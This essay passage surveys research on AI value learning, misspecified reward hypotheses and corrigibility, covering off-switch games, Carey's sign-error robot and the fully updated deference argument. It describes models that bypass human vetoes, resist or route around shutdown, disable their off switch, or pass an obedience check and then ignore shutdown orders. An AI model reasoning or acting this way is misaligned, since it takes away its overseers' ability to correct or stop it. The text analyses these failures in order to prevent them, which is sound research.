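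Uncertainty about values is easier to handle than uncertainty about the world in one way, because the robot can ask whether its owner would mind losing the boxes without first throwing them away. It is harder in other ways, because somebody has to choose a common scale for value hypotheses, whereas world-models all predict rewards on a single scale that the agent observes. The posteriors of value hypotheses also depend on the assumed error rate.

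Cohen and Hutter informally discuss one case that is partly about objectives. Suppose an operator types in the agent's rewards, and the record fits both the hypothesis that reward equals the number typed and the hypothesis that it equals the operator's satisfaction. A Bayesian agent that maximizes expected reward might take over the keyboard to find out which is right. A sufficiently pessimistic agent keeps both hypotheses and has no reason to seize the keyboard, because doing so has a low value under the second. Cohen and Hutter say they don't regard this as settling the matter.

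### What the mentor has to provide

| Method | What it needs from people |
|---|---|
| Regret-based elicitation | True answers to yes-or-no questions about rewards |
| Pessimistic agent | A mentor who can take over at any step and doesn't cause the disaster |
| Golden Handcuffs | One or more mentors of the same kind |
| Asking for help | A mentor who shows what to do now, and whose actions also work in similar situations |
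| Abstaining | No mentor, but a policy that works in familiar situations and a harmless way to do nothing |

Cohen and Hutter's mentor only has to do the task in the usual way, whereas a supervisor who vetoes bad plans has to recognise the danger in them. Someone who would never mix bleach with ammonia may not notice that step nine of a robot's cleaning plan does so. The mentor's role therefore seems much more realistic to ask of a person, especially when the agent can make plans that people don't understand.

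The difficulty is that the mentor inherits whatever situation the agent has created. The theorem on unprecedented events limits only what the agent does on its own steps. If the agent hands over a car two seconds before a crash, and the crash then happens under the mentor's control, the theorem still holds. A designer therefore needs a mentor who can act safely from the states the agent reaches, which is harder to check than whether the mentor usually behaves well. (Handing over is also the agent's own decision, which is different from accepting a command to shut down.)

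A mentor's mistakes can also weaken an agent's guarantee. The pessimistic agent's guarantee no longer covers an event once the mentor has caused it. With Golden Handcuffs, the protection can last longer, because a larger $L$ can require the event to have happened several times before the agent's own policy may cause it again. Plaut's agents that ask for help can have an imperfect mentor, but they are guaranteed only to do nearly as well as that mentor.

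Replacing the mentor with a learned imitation would make help easier to get, but it would also remove much of the protection. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, examine the common practice of training a language model for reward while penalizing it for moving too far from an earlier model that only predicts text. They show that this penalty can fail to restrain the new model when the earlier model is a Bayesian predictor of what someone would do. In an unfamiliar situation, such a predictor has to allow for many things the person might do, including some that a real mentor would never do.

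## When the true objective is missing or people are misread

Error budgets, floor rules and α-sets give the true hypothesis time to recover from a run of answers that count against it by chance. This helps only if the hypothesis is among the candidates and people's answers support it in the long run. Collecting more answers won't add a hypothesis the designer left out, and it makes the error worse when people's answers consistently count against the true one.

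### What learners do without the right hypothesis

In an example from *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (2018), a woman pushes a robot arm because she wants it to stay farther from her. The robot has no hypothesis about distance from people. Her push also changes the arm's distance from the table, so the robot wrongly learns to move closer to the table. In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) argue that keeping track of uncertainty doesn't prevent this, because the robot still assumes that one of its hypotheses is correct.

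The consequences depend on how the learner eliminates hypotheses. Suppose a household robot has two hypotheses about its owner, "wants tidiness" and "wants quiet", but the owner, when asked to choose between two plans, decides by how strongly the cleaning products smell. If smell is unrelated to tidiness and noise, each hypothesis predicts about half the answers correctly. After 20 answers, 9 might contradict the tidiness hypothesis and 11 the quiet hypothesis.

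| Learner | Result |
|---|---|
| Strict version space | Empty after about three answers on average |
| Error budget of five | Each hypothesis lasts about 12 answers on average, then the set is empty |
| Posterior, assuming 1% of answers are false | Odds of 9,801 to 1 for tidiness over quiet |

Strict elimination handles random slips worst, but it gives the earliest warning here. The error budget delays the warning, and the posterior gives none. The designer can't tell from an empty set of candidates alone what caused it, but repeating some of the questions can help, because contradictions from a missing objective will return and most of those from slips will not.

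*Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* shows that when no candidate is correct, the posterior concentrates near the one with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth, which measures how badly a candidate predicts the data. The posterior can also become confident in one candidate when none is better than another. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014) discusses a model with only two candidates, which give an event a probability of 20% and 80%. If the true probability is 50%, both are equally wrong, yet after 100 observations there is a 76% chance that the posterior gives one of them a probability of at least 99.6%.

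The least wrong candidate may still be a terrible guide to action. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) imagine an agent that controls two railway switches. People rate three of the four possible settings 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and they rate the fourth, which makes two trains collide, 0. An agent could agree with people about the first three settings but cause the collision because it rates that setting 1. Cross and colleagues prove that if people rate no outcome as perfect, disagreement about a single outcome is enough for a powerful optimizer to bring about the worst one. With ten switches, an agent could agree with people about 99.9% of the 1,024 settings and still choose the worst. The theorem proves only that such value functions exist, so it doesn't show how often a learner would arrive at one.

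### Noticing that nothing fits

Bobu and colleagues give a posterior its own version of the empty-set alarm. Their robot uses the noisy-choice model, but instead of fixing the rationality coefficient $\beta$, it infers $\beta$ together with the weights $\theta$. A $\beta$ of zero means that a demonstration carries no information about $\theta$. The robot raises a flag when the most probable $\beta$ is below a threshold for every $\theta$. (All the weight vectors have length 1, because otherwise doubling $\theta$ and halving $\beta$ would give the same predictions.)

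They illustrate this with a robot arm that moves cups from a shelf to a table and whose objective has three features: efficiency, distance from the table and distance from a laptop. A real person's imperfect demonstration of keeping the cup near the table still led to the right weights, with a moderately high $\beta$. A flawless simulated demonstration of keeping the cup away from the person's body left the posterior spread almost evenly over all the weights, at the lowest values of $\beta$. The robot could therefore distinguish a clumsy demonstration from one that its features couldn't explain. It can stop and ask for clarification, or ignore the input and carry on. Ignoring the input keeps the robot from learning the wrong weights, but it still moves the cup too close to the person.

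The alarm works less well when the learner has more hypotheses. Bobu and colleagues warn that a learner with an expressive set of hypotheses may explain an objective outside that set fairly well and mistake the remainder for noise. If the hypotheses are weighted sums of ten features, some set of weights will fit 20 coin-flip answers perfectly about half the time, and with 100 features the same is true of 200 answers. The absence of an alarm is therefore weak evidence that the set is adequate. *Brittleness of Bayesian Inference Under Finite Information in a Continuous World* (2013) makes the general point that tests can show that a model is wrong but never that it is right.

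### Adding the missing feature

Once the robot detects that its reward is missing a feature, it can ask a person to teach that feature. In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu and Tomlin, 2020), the person guides the robot's arm from a place where the missing feature is strong, such as right beside a laptop, to one where it is weak. The robot learns the feature from a few of these "feature traces" and adds it to its reward. This took less data than learning a reward directly from raw measurements, and the resulting reward generalized better. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022) extends the method to demonstrations, where the person first has to teach every feature separately.

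Each added feature requires more questions as well as more traces. With central cuts, the number of questions needed to guarantee a given precision doubles when the number of weights goes from ten to twenty. Adding hundreds of features in advance, in case one matters, would require many more questions and traces and also delay the alarm for any feature still missing.

Having a feature in the set doesn't help much if nobody teaches it. A person showing a robot how to carry coffee may steer carefully around a laptop but forget to keep the cup away from people. This gives the robot misleading evidence that distance from people doesn't matter. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) detects such neglected features and requests new demonstrations of them. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) instead use comparisons, which are easier to answer. Their robot keeps what it learned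 about the well-taught features and resets its beliefs about the neglected ones to a flat prior. In simulation, this beat the standard method by up to 30.8% when the robot could ask only a few questions.

Resetting the prior restores hypotheses that poor teaching had made improbable, which is impossible if the learner has deleted them. But Merker and colleagues also concentrate the prior near zero for features that a language model labels irrelevant. If a label is wrong, the robot has nearly ruled out a real preference before asking any questions. Their method also needs the right features to be in its list of candidates.

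The post *value learning in the absence of ground truth* argues that a complete list of candidate objectives probably can't exist, because people's values depend so much on context that there may be no single fixed objective to include.

### Errors that point the same way

Now suppose the true objective is in the set, but the robot shows a "quiet" score for each plan and the owner reads it as a noise score. Every answer that depends on quiet is then reversed. These errors accumulate, whereas random ones tend to cancel out over time.

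If the true objective and a rival start out equally likely, $k$ biased answers that fit only the rival make the odds against the true objective $99^k$ to 1 at an assumed error rate of 1%, and $4^k$ to 1 at 20%.

| Biased answers | Odds against the truth, assuming 1% | Assuming 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | 4 |
| 3 | 970,299 | 64 |
| 5 | About 9.5 billion | 1,024 |
| 10 | About $9 \times 10^{19}$ | About 1 million |

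A higher assumed error rate slows the collapse but doesn't reverse it. Measuring the person's average error rate doesn't solve the problem either. If 95 of 100 answers are true, but the five false ones are the only ones that distinguish the truth from its rival, the learner could know the 5% average exactly and still reach odds of 2.5 million to 1 against the truth. The average matters less than how often people err on the questions that separate the two hypotheses. If they err on more than half of those, asking more of them moves the learner further toward the rival at any assumed error rate below 50%.

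Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, find that a very mild error in the model of people can produce a very large error in the inferred reward. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, also construct small biases that cause arbitrarily large errors. But they identify conditions they consider reasonable under which the error in the reward grows only in proportion to the error in the model, so better models of people reliably lead to better rewards.

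One practical remedy is to trust suspicious answers less. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, have a language model estimate the probability $D$ that a cognitive bias influenced each preference. They then set the rationality coefficient for that preference to

$$\beta = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-s(\tau - D)}}$$

where $\tau$ is a threshold and $s$ sets how sharply trust falls around it. If this lowered $\beta$ from 1 to 0.1 for five biased answers, the odds against the truth would be about 10 to 1 instead of 9.5 billion to 1.

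Horter and colleagues trained models on data in which three out of four preferences favoured the biased response. Models trained with the adjustment were significantly less likely to prefer biased responses than models trained without it. But they used puzzles with known solutions, and they needed those solutions to set $\tau$ and $s$. In the Linda problem, for example, most people judge "bank teller and feminist" more probable than "bank teller", though the first can't be more probable than the second. Preferring a quiet house to a tidy one isn't that kind of mistake, and a judge that treats it as one will discount a real preference.

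### Preferences or irrationality?

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that behaviour can't settle which choices are mistakes. They split a person into a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$, which turns the reward into behaviour and contains all the person's biases. The person's policy is then $\pi = p(R)$. They assume that the AI already knows $\pi$ perfectly, so no further observation can help. Many different pairs still fit. For an owner who always picks the quieter plan, they include these:

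| How the owner chooses | What the owner wants |
|---|---|
| Sensibly | Quiet |
| By always picking the worst option | Noise |
| By taking the action that scores highest at that moment | To do exactly what they do |
| By fixed habit, whatever they want | Nothing |

Any reward function fits any behaviour if the planner is a fixed habit. If we assume nothing about the planner, then whatever the AI does, its loss is at least half the worst possible loss under some reward function that fits the behaviour.

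The usual response to such ambiguity is Occam's razor, which favours the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces the pair. A program that produces the policy needs only a few more instructions to produce either of the last two rows, so these are about as simple as any explanation can be. The second row is about as simple as the first. If $-p$ is the planner that treats every reward as its negative, then

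$$(-p)(-R) = p(R) = \pi$$

and the only extra length comes from two minus signs. They also conjecture that the sensible account is more complex than the simplest ones, because it has to specify which of a person's countless choices are biased and by how much. They support this with the complexity of known biases, people's disagreements about what is rational, and the long failure to find a simple theory of human rationality.

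The conjecture is the weakest part of the argument. A sensible account of a person is complicated, but so is the person's behaviour. If the brain combines something like goals with something like planning, the sensible account may be the shortest way to generate the behaviour, and the absurd accounts would then be slightly longer. The sensible account contains extra information about biases, but the shortest program for producing something often contains information that isn't in its output.

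Another reply is that the argument proves too much, since it would also stop physicists from separating the laws of nature from the universe's starting conditions: a "law" could list everything that ever happens. But physicists can tolerate some ambiguity. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* points out that if two versions of general relativity make identical predictions, it makes no practical difference which one is used. An AI that serves its owner, however, has to act on the reward alone, and wanting quiet and wanting noise call for opposite actions.

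The replies weaken the case against simplicity, but they don't show that behaviour is enough to identify what someone wants. Even if the sensible account is the simplest, its reversed version is only slightly longer, and no observation will change the odds between them. Asking the owner doesn't solve this, because the answer is also behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that designers must supply "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want and what counts as a mistake. People seem to share many of these assumptions, since they often agree about when someone has acted irrationally.

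With such assumptions in place, a learner can sometimes detect a bias by experiment. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies an observer who sees a user's choices but not how well they turn out. Suppose a restaurant serves a good meal 40% of the time, and the user mistakes half the bad meals for good ones. That user behaves exactly like an unbiased user whose restaurant serves a good meal 70% of the time. So an observer who starts out 30% sure that the user is biased will still be 30% sure after watching a thousand meals.

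The observer has a better chance of detecting confirmation bias, in which people discount bad news about an option they already like. If the observer makes the chosen option fail many times in a row, an unbiased user will give up on it and a strongly biased one will keep choosing it. The test separates two models of the user that the designer has already written down, so it doesn't refute Armstrong and Mindermann.

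### Means treated as ends

A learner can misread a person even when the person makes no mistake. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives the example of Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may like vegetables more, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. An assistant should cook more vegetables in the first case and look for healthier ice cream in the second.

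Their main example has three states. The agent starts in a common state with a reward of 0. Each time it tries to move on, it has a small probability $\varepsilon$ of reaching an intermediate state. That state has a reward of −1, and the agent can stay there or go on to the goal, which has a large reward $M$. The agent then returns from the goal to the common state. The best policy always moves on, while the worst stays in the intermediate state forever and gets an average reward of −1.

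Let $V_*$ be the long-run value of each state, which includes the rewards that a good policy can expect afterwards. The intermediate step has a low reward but a high value, because the goal comes next. Marklund and colleagues say that a learned reward $\hat r$ conflates the two to degree $\lambda$ if, apart from its scale and zero point,

$$\hat r = (1-\lambda)\,r + \lambda V_*$$

They prove that for any fixed degree of conflation above zero, an agent that maximizes $\hat r$ gets the worst possible average reward if $M$ is large enough and $\varepsilon$ small enough. With $M = 1{,}000$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the best policy earns about 9.8 per time step, but a conflation of just over 1.1% makes the agent stay at the intermediate step. It can collect a modest false reward there at every time step, while the goal is available only about once in a hundred time steps.

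Common methods of reward learning can produce this conflation. A sensible person asked to compare the intermediate step with the common state prefers the intermediate step because it leads to the goal. If a learner interprets this answer as being about immediate reward, the answer contradicts the true reward, which is −1 at the intermediate step and 0 in the common state. A strict learner would therefore rule out the true reward after one reasonable answer.

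More data doesn't help. Marklund and colleagues consider unlimited comparisons between single moves from the same state. They assume that people judge states by their long-run value and that the comparisons link all the states. The standard method then learns $V_*$ itself, up to a constant. In the three-state example, this produces the worst outcome when $\varepsilon$ is small, even if $M$ is only slightly above 1.

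The theorems about severe misalignment cover only this example, and Marklund and colleagues expect their exact definition of conflation to be too restrictive for real settings. But something similar has happened in practice. In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, an agent with a learned reward had to climb a ladder to reach a key. It stayed on the top rung indefinitely because it received reward for being close to success.

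### Holding some probability in reserve

A designer who worries about misreading people could reserve a probability $m$ for the possibility that the answers carry no information about values. In that case the answers should leave the prior unchanged, as they do in Bobu and colleagues' model when $\beta = 0$. The overall weight of a hypothesis is then

$$(1-m)\,P(h \mid D) + m\,P(h)$$

Suppose the true hypothesis has a prior of 0.25, and a few biased answers have reduced its posterior to one in a million. With $m = 0.01$, its weight is $0.99 \times 0.000001 + 0.01 \times 0.25$, or about 0.0025. If this hypothesis is that the attic boxes hold keepsakes, and the remaining weight is on the owner wanting the space, an expected-value robot would leave the boxes alone when losing them is worse than about −2,400. With a weight of one in a million, the loss would have to be worse than about −6 million.

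The reserve does nothing for an objective that the designer left out, since $m$ times a prior of zero is still zero. It also doesn't stay at 1%, because Bayes' rule applies to $m$ too. Let $P_0(D)$ be the probability of the answers if they carry no information, and $P_1(D)$ their probability under the ordinary model, averaged over its hypotheses. The updated reserve is

$$m' = \frac{m\,P_0(D)}{m\,P_0(D) + (1-m)\,P_1(D)}$$

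Suppose uninformative answers are coin flips, and the leading hypothesis has a prior of 25% and gives a 99% probability to each answer that fits it. If the first ten answers all fit, $m$ falls from 1% to about 0.004%. If the first 20 all fit, $m$ falls to about 5 in 100 million, and the reserve adds almost nothing to the probability of any hypothesis.

An owner who consistently misreads the quiet score produces this kind of orderly record, so the reserve vanishes when the learner needs it. When the owner chooses by smell instead, neither hypothesis fits, coin flips explain the answers far better, and $m$ rises almost to 1. The reserve therefore signals a missing objective but gives little protection against consistent misreading.

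Every hypothesis keeps at least $m$ times its prior forever if the alternative explanation predicts the same answers as the leading hypothesis. One such explanation is that the owner picks quiet plans out of fixed habit, whatever they want. No answer then changes the odds, as with Biechy and colleagues' restaurant-goer. A designer could also guarantee this minimum by fixing $m$ by hand. In both cases, a hypothesis that predicts a large enough loss will restrain the robot permanently, whatever ordinary answers the owner gives.

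Asking the owner a question with a known answer may help more. The designer can play the owner a loud recording and a silent one and ask which should get the higher quiet score. A wrong answer would expose the misreading, as long as the owner reads the scores the same way in the test as in the robot's other questions.

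## Whether an uncertain AI accepts correction

If a learner has settled on the wrong objective, people can limit the damage by correcting the learner or switching it off, if it lets them. Corrigibility is an AI system's disposition to accept correction and shutdown from the people responsible for it. Some researchers hope that uncertainty makes an AI corrigible, because an AI that isn't sure what people want should accept a veto from someone who knows better. If so, designers have another reason not to eliminate value hypotheses early. The argument works in a simple model, but it depends on conditions that a capable AI may not meet.

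### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that could take an action worth $U$ to a person. The person knows $U$, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot tries to get the best result for the person and has three options. It can act immediately and bypass oversight, switch itself off, which is worth 0, or propose the action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the robot off.

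A person who makes no mistakes allows the action exactly when $U$ is at least zero. Waiting is then worth $\mathbb{E}[\max(U, 0)]$ and acting is worth $\mathbb{E}[U]$, so the robot's incentive to wait is

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)] - \max(\mathbb{E}[U],\,0)$$

The value to the robot of allowing a human veto is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. The veto blocks the action in the bad cases and allows it in the good ones.

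Suppose the household robot assigns a 0.99 probability that emptying the attic is worth +1 to its owner and a 0.01 probability that it is worth −50, because the boxes might hold keepsakes.

| | Both hypotheses kept | "Keepsakes" deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Act without asking | 0.99 − 0.50 = 0.49 | 1 |
| Propose and wait | 0.99 + 0 = 0.99 | 1 |
| Gain from waiting | 0.50 | 0 |

While the robot keeps both hypotheses, it will wait for the owner's answer as long as the penalty for asking is less than 0.50. Once it has deleted the keepsakes hypothesis, any drawback to asking, such as a minute's delay, makes it act without asking. If the boxes did hold keepsakes, the owner loses 50, even though they would have said no if asked.

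The gain of 0.50 is the probability of the keepsakes hypothesis times its loss, the product $pL$ in the stakes rule for eliminations. Deleting a hypothesis can also stop the robot from asking, which makes $L$ larger, so a designer who uses the rule should account for this effect.

### People who sometimes press the wrong button

The robot has a reason to wait only because the owner's decision depends on $U$. If the switch went off at random, the robot could always do at least as well by choosing the better of acting and switching off.

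Real people are somewhere in between. Suppose the owner gives the wrong response with probability $e$, whichever hypothesis is true. Waiting is then worth $0.99(1-e) - 0.50e$, or $0.99 - 1.49e$, which is more than 0.49 as long as $e$ is below about 34%. More generally, if an action loses $L$ with probability $p$ and otherwise gains $G$, and acting looks better than switching off, the robot waits when

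$$e < \frac{pL}{pL + (1-p)G}$$

| Probability of "keepsakes" | Highest error rate at which the robot still waits |
|---|---|
| 1% | 34% |
| 0.1% | 4.8% |
| 0.01% | 0.5% |
| Deleted | 0% |

The last row is an instance of a result that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove: a robot that is certain of $U$ is willing to wait only for a person who never errs. They also give a formula for a robot whose belief about $U$ is a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$:

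$$\Delta = \sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)] - |\mu|\Pr(C)$$

Here $\pi(U)$ is the probability that the person allows an action worth $U$, so its slope $\pi'$ measures how strongly their decision depends on $U$. $C$ is the event that the person overrides what the robot would have chosen alone. The term $|\mu|\Pr(C)$ is the loss the robot would expect if those overrides were random.

That loss can outweigh the benefit, and sometimes it should. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car has little doubt about what it should do, and the toddler is a poor judge of driving, so an off switch would make the journey more dangerous.

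*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) solves the game for any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), the robot must learn the person's utilities from their stated preferences. When the person isn't fully rational, the robot leaves its off switch alone only if it represents its own uncertainty. A system that acts on a single fitted reward function, as language models trained on people's comparisons usually do, doesn't meet this condition.

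In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, robots that were more uncertain than their evidence justified had a stronger incentive to wait but produced less value, so designers can't solve the problem by making the robot as unsure as possible. The loss of value was greater when the robot had more actions to choose from, because a very uncertain robot can't tell which one to propose.

### When the AI knows something the person doesn't

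In the original game, the person knows everything relevant. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives each side private information. In its main example, an AI has code that will delete some files. Only the person knows whether their computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and only the AI knows which version the code suits. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

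| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always waits, someone with version 1.0 should refuse, because running the code is worth −1 to them on average, and someone with version 2.0 should accept. The average result is then 1. It rises to 7/4 if the AI runs the older code without asking and waits only when it has the newer code. The best policy therefore bypasses the person half the time, even though the person never errs and both sides want the same thing.

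Garber and colleagues prove that the AI can always wait without losing value if it knows nothing that the person doesn't. They also construct cases where giving the person more information, or giving the AI less, makes the AI defer less, although the proof might suggest the opposite.

Communication has similarly mixed effects. If the AI could say which code it had, the person would approve only the two good combinations. The average would rise to 2, and always waiting would be optimal. But Garber and colleagues show that a channel too narrow to carry everything the AI knows can make it defer less than it would with no channel. Nobody in these examples is unsure about the payoffs or has eliminated a value hypothesis, so a designer who keeps every hypothesis may still get an AI that bypasses people. (The model covers a single round and assumes that asking is free.)

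### A robot with a sign error

The off-switch argument also assumes that one of the robot's hypotheses about people's values is true, even though the robot is uncertain which one. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows what can happen when a programmer's mistake makes this assumption false. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) is the framework behind the off-switch game, in which a person and a robot share a reward that only the person knows.

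In Carey's game, a safe action is worth 1 and a risky one is worth $2 - 52\theta$. The risky action is therefore worth 2 if $\theta$ is 0 and −50 if $\theta$ is 1. The person knows $\theta$, while the robot initially assigns equal probability to both values. There is a 10% chance that the robot's reward model has a sign error and calculates $2 + 52\theta$ instead.

A faulty robot expects the risky action to yield 2 or 54, both more than 1, so it takes that action whatever the person orders and whatever its posterior for $\theta$ is. In half of these cases $\theta$ is 1, so 5% of all games end at −50, which contributes −2.5 to the average. Even if everything else goes perfectly, the average is −1.05.

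A shutdown button along the way doesn't help if the robot decides for itself whether to obey. The robot treats the order to stop as evidence about $\theta$, but under its faulty model, carrying on is better for either value of $\theta$, so although it has kept both hypotheses, neither gives it a reason to stop.

Carey then hard-codes the robot to shut down on command. The person can order the safe action and press the button if the robot starts on the risky one. A working robot earns 1 and a faulty one earns 0, for an average of 0.9. But if a faulty robot can reach the same outcome by a route where the button doesn't work, it takes that route, and the −50 returns.

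Changing the rewards doesn't reliably prevent a robot from resisting shutdown. If the designer gives the robot a large reward for shutting down, working robots shut down too and the person gets nothing. If the reward exactly equals what the robot expected to get by continuing, it accepts shutdown when avoiding the button would slightly reduce its total reward. It avoids the button when doing so would slightly increase that total, perhaps because it can use the button's hardware for something else.

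The game shows that the AI's uncertainty has to cover whatever the programmers got wrong. It can't show how common such errors are, because the 10% figure is only an illustration. Carey suggests relying on a small module, simple enough to verify, that can shut the system down even when the rest of the code is badly wrong. The system would also need some incentive to keep the module.

### Obeying first and checking the model

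*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) proposes a check that a robot can run on its own hypotheses. The robot in the paper receives an order at each step, uses the orders to infer the weights of the person's reward, and takes the action that is best under its estimate. As it learns, it obeys less, until it follows only the orders that are actually best. This benefits a person who makes mistakes, as long as the robot's model is right.

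If the robot's model lacks features that matter to the person, it obeys less than it should and can do worse than a robot that follows every order. If the model has irrelevant extra features, it obeys more than it needs to but still ends up doing as well as possible. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend erring toward too many features rather than too few.

Their remedy for missing features, policy mixing, starts with a period in which the robot follows every order. The robot fits weights to each order separately and checks whether the ordered action is best under those weights. Frequent failures suggest that its features can't explain what the person wants, so it stays obedient. If failures are rare, it starts to use its own judgement. In simulations with an initial period of ten orders, this helped robots with missing features and did not hurt the others' performance in the long run.

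Carey objects that the check relies on the robot's model of the world, which may also be wrong. Suppose the robot mistakes two actions, one good and one bad, for the same action. The person always chooses the good one, and the robot seems to predict every choice perfectly. After the initial period, it carries out the bad one every time. If the good action is shutting down, the robot will pass the check and then ignore shutdown orders forever.

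### Fully updated deference

Even a perfectly specified value learner may stop deferring once it has learned enough. AI alignment researchers call this the problem of fully updated deference. The argument has five premises:

1. An uncertain AI accepts a veto because the veto tells it something about the true objective.
2. It can also learn about that objective in other ways, for example by watching people or asking them questions.
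3. Once it has learned all it can, a veto tells it nothing new. If some uncertainty remains that no evidence can resolve, the AI maximizes a fixed average over the remaining hypotheses.
4. If it is much better than people at pursuing that average, it expects a worse result when they switch it off.
5. A capable AI can foresee all this, so it already has a reason to avoid shutdown, finish learning and then act.

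If these premises are right, uncertainty makes an AI corrigible only for a while. An AI whose final average differs from what people want will resist them just as an AI with a fixed wrong objective would.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their result assumes the veto is the robot's only source of information. Suppose the owner in the attic example errs 2% of the time, which makes waiting worth about 0.960. If the robot could instead disable its switch and find out what the boxes hold, with a penalty of 0.01, that would be worth 0.98, so it would disable the switch even though it still considers both hypotheses. *The Veto Variable* (2026) points out that deference depends on where else the agent can get the same information, as well as on how well calibrated its uncertainty is.

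Ivan Vendrov, an AI researcher, replied that the important question is whether the AI is right to expect a worse result from shutdown. If it is right about the true objective, people should want it to carry on, and more capable AIs should be wrong less often. The usual example of the problem gives the true objective a prior of zero. Vendrov argued that if the prior is above zero, the remaining problems are the familiar one of choosing a good prior and commercial pressure to train AIs more for effective action than for accurate beliefs.

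This reply seems right about where the problem lies, but it is less reassuring than it might appear. An AI's rule for learning values determines what it counts as a mistake about values. If that rule leads the AI to consistently misread people's answers, as with the robot whose owner read a quiet score backwards, greater intelligence will make the AI better at pursuing the wrong result without fixing the rule.

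Paul Christiano, who pioneered training AI from human feedback, commented that many researchers want corrigibility because they doubt that anyone will find a learning rule that gives the right answer even in the limit of unlimited data. For them, the argument shows that uncertainty doesn't remove the need for such a rule. He added that uncertainty could still be useful if that limit is far away, or if other work makes value learning good enough in the meantime. Vendrov replied that the two of them disagreed only about how best to explain the problem.

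Another defender of the approach accepts that deference should eventually end, arguing that nobody can reasonably want a rational agent to let people change its mind forever without concluding that those people are confused. People could still correct the AI with strong evidence. The defender holds that about 30 bits of evidence, or odds of a billion to one, should convince the AI that its hypotheses are missing something, and that it should then invent new ones.

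At an assumed error rate of 20%, each answer that contradicts the leading hypothesis and fits a rival provides two bits of evidence, so 15 such answers would be enough. At 1%, five would be enough. This is a reasonable amount to ask for if people have time to provide it. But Bayes' rule only redistributes probability among existing hypotheses, so the designer has to add a procedure for inventing new ones. The AI also has to judge whether frightened people have noticed a real fault or are merely confused, and a wrong model of people could make it misjudge this.

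### Would keeping every hypothesis preserve deference?

A learner that never deletes a hypothesis avoids the zero in the attic table, but it may still stop deferring. If the keepsakes hypothesis survives with a probability of one in a million, it adds only 0.00005 to the value of waiting. If asking reduces the payoff by 0.01, the robot acts without asking unless the possible loss is greater than 10,000. An agent using the worst-case rule would wait however small the probability was, but that rule can cause paralysis.

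A designer could instead fix a permanent minimum probability of 1% for a hypothesis, which keeps the gain from waiting at about 0.50 in the attic example. This preserves deference, but the robot also has to ask before emptying an attic that its owner has told it a thousand times to empty. At most a hundred hypotheses can be guaranteed 1% each, so the designer has to choose which ones to protect. The protected hypotheses won't help if they all contain the same sign error.

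The choice of protected hypotheses also affects how much human error the robot tolerates. Suppose the designer permanently reserves another 1% probability for the hypothesis that emptying the attic is worth +50, perhaps because the floor is about to collapse. An owner who wrongly says no could now do great harm, so the highest error rate at which the robot still waits falls from 34% to 25%.

Neither measure works if the person's answers no longer distinguish the hypotheses. Suppose the robot thinks its owner would veto the plan half the time whatever the boxes hold. The robot would then learn nothing about the boxes from a veto, and waiting would be worth only half of the 0.49 it expects from acting, even if it permanently kept 1% on the keepsakes hypothesis.

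This creates a dilemma for anyone who wants the AI's uncertainty to last. The AI has reason to defer to people only if their behaviour reveals their values, but if it does, the AI can learn from it and stop deferring. The best way out may be to rely on people continuing to learn new things. An owner who has just opened a box knows something the robot could not have learned from past answers, so their veto is informative even if the robot already understands their values perfectly. This kind of deference lasts only while people know relevant facts that the AI can't easily discover for itself.

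### Ranking deference above the task

Several researchers have therefore looked for designs in which corrigibility doesn't depend on doubt about values. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, gives an agent five separate utilities, listed here from the highest priority to the lowest:

1. Waiting for a person's approval.
2. Keeping the off switch working.
3. Telling the truth.
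4. Avoiding irreversible side effects.
5. Doing the task.

The agent maximizes a weighted sum of the five, with weights $\alpha_1 > \dots > \alpha_5$ far enough apart that gains lower on the list can't make up for a loss higher up. If the task utility is always between $-B$ and $B$, the condition for waiting is

$$\alpha_1 > \alpha_3 + \tfrac12\alpha_4 + B\alpha_5$$

The agent loses $2\alpha_1$ if it acts without approval, and can gain at most $2\alpha_3 + \alpha_4 + 2B\alpha_5$ from lying, side effects and the task together. With $B = 50$ and weights of 204 for approval, 102 for truth, 101 for side effects and 1 for the task, the loss is 408 and the greatest possible gain is 405.

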